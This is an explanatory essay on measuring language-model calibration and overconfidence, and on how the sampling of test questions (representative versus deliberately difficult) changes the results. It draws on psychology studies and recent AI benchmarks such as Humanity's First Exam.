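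LifeEval seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, because the reasoning models' confidence on it rose by about 0.83 points for each point of accuracy, nearly as much as the students' estimates. Much of the conflict disappears when similar models are compared. Xu and colleagues tested older chat models, and GPT-4o's confidence on LifeEval rose by only about 0.4 points per point of accuracy. LifeEval also states the difficulty in the question, whereas a model has to estimate how hard a chemistry problem is. On LifeEval, o3's confidence changed by about 0.8 points per point of accuracy, but between simple math problems and Humanity's Last Exam it changed by only 0.4.

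### Estimating before answering

Xu and colleagues also showed models ten questions and asked them to estimate how many they could answer, without answering any. The researchers then asked for the answers in a separate prompt. They tried this with GPT-4o on 100 random questions from SimpleQA and 100 from NQ-open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine.

| Procedure | NQ-open: correct | NQ-open: confidence | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: confidence |
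|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question and rate the answer | 74% | 77% | 31% | 87% |
| Answer ten questions, then estimate the score | 74% | 78% | 36% | 78% |
| Estimate the score without answering | 74% | 75% | 36% | 25% |

The last two rows are the most directly comparable because both use a score out of ten. Before answering, GPT-4o correctly expected to do far worse on SimpleQA, but after answering, it expected the same score on both sets.

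GPT-4o evidently could recognize that SimpleQA's questions were hard, but it failed to account for this when it had an answer to defend or just to rate. It can't have learned the test's reputation, because this version of GPT-4o came out before SimpleQA. SimpleQA's builders kept questions that GPT-4 models had answered wrongly, which could have selected for misleading questions that look no harder than others. But a model can't foresee its failures on such questions, so they don't easily explain GPT-4o's overconfidence here.

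*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether it is likely to solve the problem, from its confidence after reasoning, which concerns whether a particular answer is correct. The two can rightly differ on a single question, but over a whole set both should average out to the share of correct answers. The distinction therefore does not justify the jump in confidence from 25% to 78%.

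The evidence is still limited, as it comes from one model and only ten groups of ten questions from each set. Estimating first also made models underconfident on some easy material. On college biology, Llama 3 70B's calibration error rose from 1 point to 17.

### Whose answer it is

When researchers keep the questions the same, the choice of questions cannot explain a change in confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) changed only who seemed to have given the answer. They showed six open-weight models a multiple-choice question with one of its options as the answer, either as the model's own reply or in the user's message. The model then rated how likely the answer was to be correct.

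They did this for all four options of each question, so exactly a quarter of the answers were right in both conditions. The models' confidence was higher when the answer seemed to be their own, by 18 points on average when they gave a percentage and by 27 when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". When the researchers instead measured the probability the model assigned to the word "true", the difference was 16 points. The difference varied a lot between models and, for percentages, was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B.

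The experiment isolates the effect of apparent authorship, since the model's knowledge, the question and the answer were the same each time. It doesn't show how large the effect is for answers a model would actually give, because most of the answers were wrong options that the researchers placed in its reply.

A similar effect may have raised confidence on HaluEval, where Michael and colleagues' prompt described the supplied answer as the model's own. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that the same argument against a model's answer changed that answer 7 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself.

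Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared each model before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured confidence from the probabilities each model gave the answer options. On the same questions, the training raised accuracy by about 4 points but raised calibration error by 13 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added nearly 3 more points of calibration error. The questions had not become harder for the models, so the extra error must come from the training.

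The role that a model plays also affects its confidence. Xu and colleagues told models to answer as people of various ages, races and genders. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet became underconfident in every role, although their accuracy barely changed. The researchers also asked models how many questions an expert or a layperson could answer. The models gave higher estimates for experts and lower ones for laypeople, but this is weaker evidence of bias because an expert should do better.

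### Adding answer options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave six models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, first as open questions and then with four options. GPT-4o-mini had written the three wrong options. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Correct | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% → 73% | 45 → 4 | 80% → 77% |
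| GPT-4-turbo | 20% → 65% | 61 → 17 | 82% → 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% → 47% | 75 → 32 | 83% → 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% → 45% | 80 → 37 | 85% → 81% |

Chhikara concluded that the options improved GPT-4o's calibration by providing external constraints. The last column, the sum of accuracy and calibration error, suggests a simpler explanation. If most of the error was overconfidence, then the models' mean confidence hardly changed and the error shrank because they got more answers right. GPT-4o looked well calibrated with options largely because its usual confidence happened to match its new accuracy.

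The experiment isolates the effect of answer format, which is large even on questions selected because models failed them. With four options, guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. Options can also undo some of the effect of the selection, because a model that would have given a popular wrong answer can rule it out if it isn't listed. But options can mislead as well. GPT-4o answered 137 questions correctly without options but got them wrong with options.

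### Adding irrelevant clues

An experimenter can write misleading questions instead of looking for them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote two versions of each of 60 graduate-level economics problems, one with an extra passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Thirty-eight models attempted both versions, with and without a request to explain the answer, five times each.

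A misleading passage lowered accuracy by 12 points, from 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost 11 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 6 points but did not protect the models from the passage.

Despite the paper's title, Akimitsu did not ask the models how confident they were in their answers. Instead, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 in separate conversations, without solving it. They rated the misleading versions 0.18 points easier, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.07), so the safer conclusion is that they did not recognize the added difficulty. If their confidence in their answers stayed the same too, the passage would have added 12 points to their overconfidence scores.

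The loss was greatest on the problems that models had rated easiest, at 18 points, compared with 6 on those rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because models had failed 42% of the problems in the hardest group on every attempt even without the passage, so they could not do worse on those.

Of these experiments, this one is most like the question about New York and Rome. The problem and its answer key stay the same, and a hidden trap alone makes the model fail. The experiment shows that misleading material can lower accuracy without any visible warning, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary questions contain such traps.

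### Longer reasoning

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied how long o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about the same questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by about 11 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence must have risen by about 5 points, roughly half as much as their accuracy. On SimpleQA, longer reasoning raised accuracy only slightly and calibration error considerably more.

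This fits the difference between what the two tests require. A model can work out the answer to a physics problem, but it can't work out when a Colombian town was founded if it doesn't already know. In that case, longer reasoning seems to make the model more confident without giving it the missing knowledge.

Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. They concluded that longer reasoning reinforces mistaken answers. But the rise could come from selecting only questions the model got wrong. Suppose longer reasoning takes a model from 60% right with 60% confidence in every answer to 80% right with 80% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated both times, yet its confidence in the remaining errors has risen by 20 points, so the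 result for all of SimpleQA is better evidence.

Other studies differ in their findings on longer reasoning. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that on tasks with several solutions, models' confidence was lower and more accurate when their chains of reasoning were longer. The difficulty of the tasks may explain part of this, since models often write more when a problem is visibly hard. Hobor and colleagues set the level of effort themselves and found no significant change in how often the models' ranges contained the true value.

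Mei and colleagues had more success when they showed a model the reasoning behind an answer in a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. A neutral request slightly raised the average calibration error, but asking the model to find flaws in the reasoning lowered it, especially on SimpleQA. Because that instruction implies that there are flaws, it may simply lower confidence in every answer. That helps on a test where models are badly overconfident, but it could hurt on one where they are not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, initially the best calibrated of the models, became worse calibrated after reviewing the reasoning.

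## Arguments about which questions a calibration test should sample

Researchers have to decide which questions a calibration test should sample before they can say whether a prompt that lowers a model's confidence is an improvement. In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a general rule for making this choice, and Gigerenzer and colleagues followed it when they drew German cities at random.

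### Brunswik's representative design

Brunswik thought that people's judgment is adapted to their environment. Experimenters usually build artificial tasks, varying one or two features and holding the rest constant. Brunswik objected that such tasks can combine features that never occur together in life, so nobody knows where else the results apply. He wanted experimenters to sample situations, preferably at random, from the environment they meant to generalize to, and called this representative design.

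Psychologists already accepted the same reasoning about people. They would not generalize from two students to all students, but they did test many students on a few hand-picked situations and generalize to all situations. Brunswik called this a double standard. Testing more people does not make up for an unrepresentative set of questions. If 10,000 people take a quiz with too many misleading questions, researchers will know the average score on those questions almost exactly, but that score will be no closer to the average for the wider population of questions.

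In a 1944 study, Brunswik had an experimenter follow a Berkeley student through her daily life over four weeks. The experimenter stopped her at 180 random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the object.

Hertwig and Ortmann, in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, give an economics example of what can go wrong without this precaution. Dyer and Kagel (1996) had construction executives bid in a laboratory auction. Many fell for the winner's curse, in which the winner tends to be whoever misjudged the value most. In the real industry, bidders who discover such a mistake can apparently back out by claiming an arithmetic error. The laboratory auction did not let bidders back out, so it was a poor guide to how well the executives do in their own industry.

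### What comparisons of the two designs found

Brunswik had no evidence that the choice of design changes results. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, looked for such evidence. They found nine studies that compared how people weigh evidence in representative and unrepresentative cases, and six of the nine reported differences.

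In one of the six, livestock experts judging the breeding quality of pigs seemed to use nine to eleven features for 64 invented pigs on paper, but fewer than three for photographs of real ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a statistical analysis of only eight photographs can hardly detect more than a few features. In another study, business students gave two features of cars different weights in the two conditions, but both sets of weights predicted their later ratings equally well.

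The clearest effects were on overconfidence and on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterward that one would have known the answer. For overconfidence, Dhami and colleagues relied on the pooled comparison by Juslin and colleagues. For hindsight bias, Winman (1997) told people the answers to questions such as whether Egypt or Bulgaria has the higher life expectancy, then asked which answer they would have chosen. Hindsight bias appeared on 42% of the selected questions and 29% of the randomly drawn ones. Some of this difference may come from difficulty, since being told the answer cannot improve a response that would have been correct anyway.

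In studies of visual perception, by contrast, representative and selected images gave much the same results. How experimenters sample their materials therefore matters more for confidence in factual answers than for visual perception.

### Which population of questions?

Representative design requires a reference class to sample from, and Brunswik conceded that his 1944 study had not defined one precisely.

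In an example adapted from Hertwig and Ortmann, someone knows only that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that capitals tend to be large. This person always picks Canberra, with 74% confidence, when asked whether it or another Australian city has more people. Canberra is the sixth-largest city on the list that Hertwig and Ortmann used, so whether the person appears overconfident depends on how far down the list the questions go.

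| Cities included | Pairs with Canberra | Right | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 largest | 39 | 34 (87%) | −13 |
| 20 largest | 19 | 14 (74%) | 0 |
| 10 largest | 9 | 4 (44%) | +30 |
| 6 largest | 5 | 0 (0%) | +74 |

The same person, with the same knowledge and stated confidence, is underconfident, calibrated or badly overconfident depending on the questions. Whether a set of questions is selected or representative depends on which population the researcher names. Hertwig and Ortmann present the five pairs in the last row as hand-picked, which they are if the population is the 20 largest cities. But they are also all the pairs that include Canberra if the population is the six largest cities.

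Hoffrage and Hertwig report the same problem with real German cities in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* The Bundesliga cue pointed to the larger city 90% of the time among cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, but only 65% of the time among the 16 with more than 300,000. Someone who relied on this cue and always said 90% would be calibrated on the first group and overconfident by 25 points on the second. Although nobody chose the pairs for their answers, narrowing the population had the same effect as a retention ratio of about 0.2. Other cues become more accurate among the larger cities. Someone who relied on land area and always said 82% would be calibrated on the first group and underconfident by 7 points on the second.

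They also describe an experiment in which Austrian students compared random pairs of American cities. Ten students who saw cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants got 72.3% right with 70.7% confidence. Another ten, who saw cities with more than 400,000, got 61.5% right with 73.6% confidence. Although both sets were random samples, only the second group was overconfident, by 12 points. The groups were small, but 40 other students whose pairs were put together differently showed a similar contrast. Students recognized more of the larger cities' names, which seems to have raised their confidence even though recognition was a poorer guide to the right answer among those cities.

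Testing people on every pair from an official list is not neutral either, because people rarely need to compare two obscure towns. Someone who learned about football teams mainly from news about large cities might report 65% confidence and be right 65% of the time on the comparisons they actually encounter. On the full list, the same person would be underconfident by 25 points.

To measure how far people can trust a language model's answers in ordinary use, a calibration test should sample the questions its users send. These are hard to sample because they differ between products and change as users learn what the model is good at. Users also tend to ask things they do not know, so there is often no answer key. If researchers keep only the questions with short, checkable answers, the results apply only to questions of that kind.

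Hoffrage and Hertwig admit that they have no general solution. They suggest using small, complete populations, such as all African states, or artificial worlds in which the experimenter controls what people learn. Researchers can also count how often things come up in newspapers and email, or interrupt people at random times, as Brunswik did. These methods help define a population, but researchers still have to decide whether it is the right one to sample.

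### The case for difficult questions

A representative sample is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose one question in a thousand leads a model to give a wrong answer with 99% confidence. A random sample of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of containing none of these. Even in a very large sample, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the overconfidence score. But if the model helps to choose drug doses, its developers most need to know about those questions. Finding a hundred of them by random sampling would take about 100,000 questions, whereas people who deliberately look for failures might need far fewer.

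Users may also ask a model misleading questions more often than a random sample suggests. People tend to ask for help when their own knowledge has failed, and the facts that misled them may also mislead the model. Attackers can use such questions deliberately. If a company lets a model approve payments whenever it is more than 95% confident, a thief needs only one kind of request that makes the model confidently wrong, and can send it repeatedly. A sample of last month's requests would be a poor measure of this risk, because the thief chooses the next ones.

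Easy tests are also bad at distinguishing models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives this as the reason for building Humanity's Last Exam, since leading models already scored above 90% on popular tests. Akimitsu points out that problems no model solves separate models as poorly as problems every model solves. In Akimitsu's set of economics problems, the models solved the easiest 99% of the time and the hardest almost never, and their scores ranged from 27% to 83%.

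Dhami and colleagues, who favor representative design, accept this argument. They cite an experiment by Rieskamp and Hoffrage (1999), in which people chose the most profitable of four companies and the researchers tried to work out which of eight strategies people were using. On randomly drawn companies, pairs of strategies made the same prediction 92% of the time on average, and each strategy predicted between 79% and 83% of people's choices. When the researchers selected groups of companies on which the strategies disagreed more, the strategies predicted between 33% and 66% of choices, which made it much easier to tell which one people used.

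But the average share of choices that the strategies predicted fell from 81% to 51%. The second figure is far too low as a measure of how well the strategies describe ordinary choices. Similarly, a difficult test may show which of two models is more overconfident while greatly exaggerating how overconfident both are in ordinary use. Even the comparison between the models is unfair if the test makers used one of them, or a closely related model, to filter the questions.

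### Whether a good judge would notice

Defenders of difficult tests can also argue that a good judge should notice when someone is asking trick questions and become less confident. If so, overconfidence on such a test is the judge's own fault.

The 1991 paper by Gigerenzer and colleagues describes a wine taster who expects some trick bottles but doesn't doubt any single one. His confidence in each answer can be inconsistent with the number he expects to get right. Suppose he is 90% confident about every bottle and is right about 90% of the typical ones, but one bottle in five is untypical and he always gets those wrong. He will be right 72% of the time, or about 36 times in 50, and he may well expect this. But if each of the 50 answers had a 90% chance of being right, he should expect 45 right answers.

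He could make the two estimates agree by saying 72% for every bottle, even though he cannot tell which ones are untypical. Gigerenzer and colleagues see no contradiction, because the two estimates have different reference classes. Their account of how people think is plausible, but he can fairly be called overconfident. If he bet on each bottle at odds that are fair for 90% confidence, he would lose money, and he already knows enough to avoid the loss.

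In the paper's sequel, the friend stops choosing unusual bottles and brings a random sample of French red wines without telling the taster. The taster's 90% confidence is now right on average, although he still expects a low total. If he had learned to say 72% for every bottle, he would now be underconfident by 18 points. That correction is right only while the friend is choosing unusual bottles, and the taster can't tell from a single bottle whether he is.

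So the argument is sound only when the judge can tell how the questions were chosen. The students in the 1991 experiments had taken quizzes before but, like the taster, did not use that experience when judging single answers. A language model often gets one question at a time, with no earlier results to learn from. Researchers could test how well a model uses information about question selection by giving it the same questions with and without a truthful description of the selection rule. A good judge should lower its confidence when given the description, by about as much as the selection formula requires.

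### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers released a test designed to expose AI models' failures on questions that people find easy (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). They used social media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models to define categories such as counting objects and following formatting rules, then wrote new questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

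A question qualified for Humanity's First Exam if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could answer it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would seem absurd. In all, 321 questions qualified. The finished test has 544 questions in families of four, each with an original question and three variations, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

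This filter is much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly every model had to fail, because a single error in 20 answers was enough. If all five models independently had a 98% chance of answering a question correctly each time, the question would still have a 33% chance of qualifying, and the models would answer it correctly 98% of the time when asked again. The requirement that a failure seem absurd could matter more for calibration, since it may favor questions on which models are very confident.

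The five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and the variations in a question family. The single-try scores measure average reliability on these questions, while the lower score is closer to worst-case reliability because one wrong answer can make a model fail despite many right ones.

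Two invented models show why both are useful. Each always states 97% confidence and is right 97% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated on average. Model A has a 97% chance of being right on every try at every question. Model B is always right on 97% of the families and always wrong on the other 3%. If each model answers all four questions in a family four times, A gets all 16 answers right in only 61% of the families, while B does so in 97%. Someone who keeps asking B about one of its bad families will get a wrong answer with 97% confidence every time.

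Real models fail more on some kinds of question than others. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' results, so a single average doesn't show where a user should be careful. The consistency score of 85.8% is not a fixed lower limit on reliability, because it would fall if the researchers asked each question more often or added more variations. It also isn't the success rate on everyday questions in general, because the questions came from a search for failures.

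These scores measure only accuracy, so they cannot show whether a model is less confident on the simple questions it is likely to fail. Each of the five best models had an accuracy of at least 96% on a single try, so its overconfidence score on those answers could not exceed 4 points, even if it assigned 99% confidence to every mistake.

Google is also running a three-week public contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This is a sensible way to find failures, but the share of contest entries that a model gets wrong will not show how often it fails in ordinary use.

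### What a test report should state

Researchers who want to say how overconfident a model is on average should name the population of questions and explain why it matters to the people who will use the result. Dhami and colleagues repeat a rule the linguist Herbert Clark gave in 1973, which is to define the population, draw an unbiased sample from it, and use a procedure others can replicate. Researchers should also report how many questions they dropped afterward and why. They should give scores for a narrower and a wider population too, since the boundary can change the result as much as it did for Canberra.

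If the aim is to find failures, researchers should report which models they used as filters, how often each one answered, how many failures a question needed to be selected, and how many candidate questions they rejected. They should also report whether the scored answers are new or the same ones used to select the questions, and whether someone checked the answer key wherever a model was confidently "wrong". The most useful result is then how much searching it took to find the failures. For example, five people might find 40 questions in a week that the model answers wrongly with more than 90% confidence. A later search of the same size could show whether such failures had become harder to find.

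One test can serve both purposes if its makers label each question as randomly drawn or deliberately chosen and report a separate score for each group. A combined score would depend on how many questions of each kind they happened to include.
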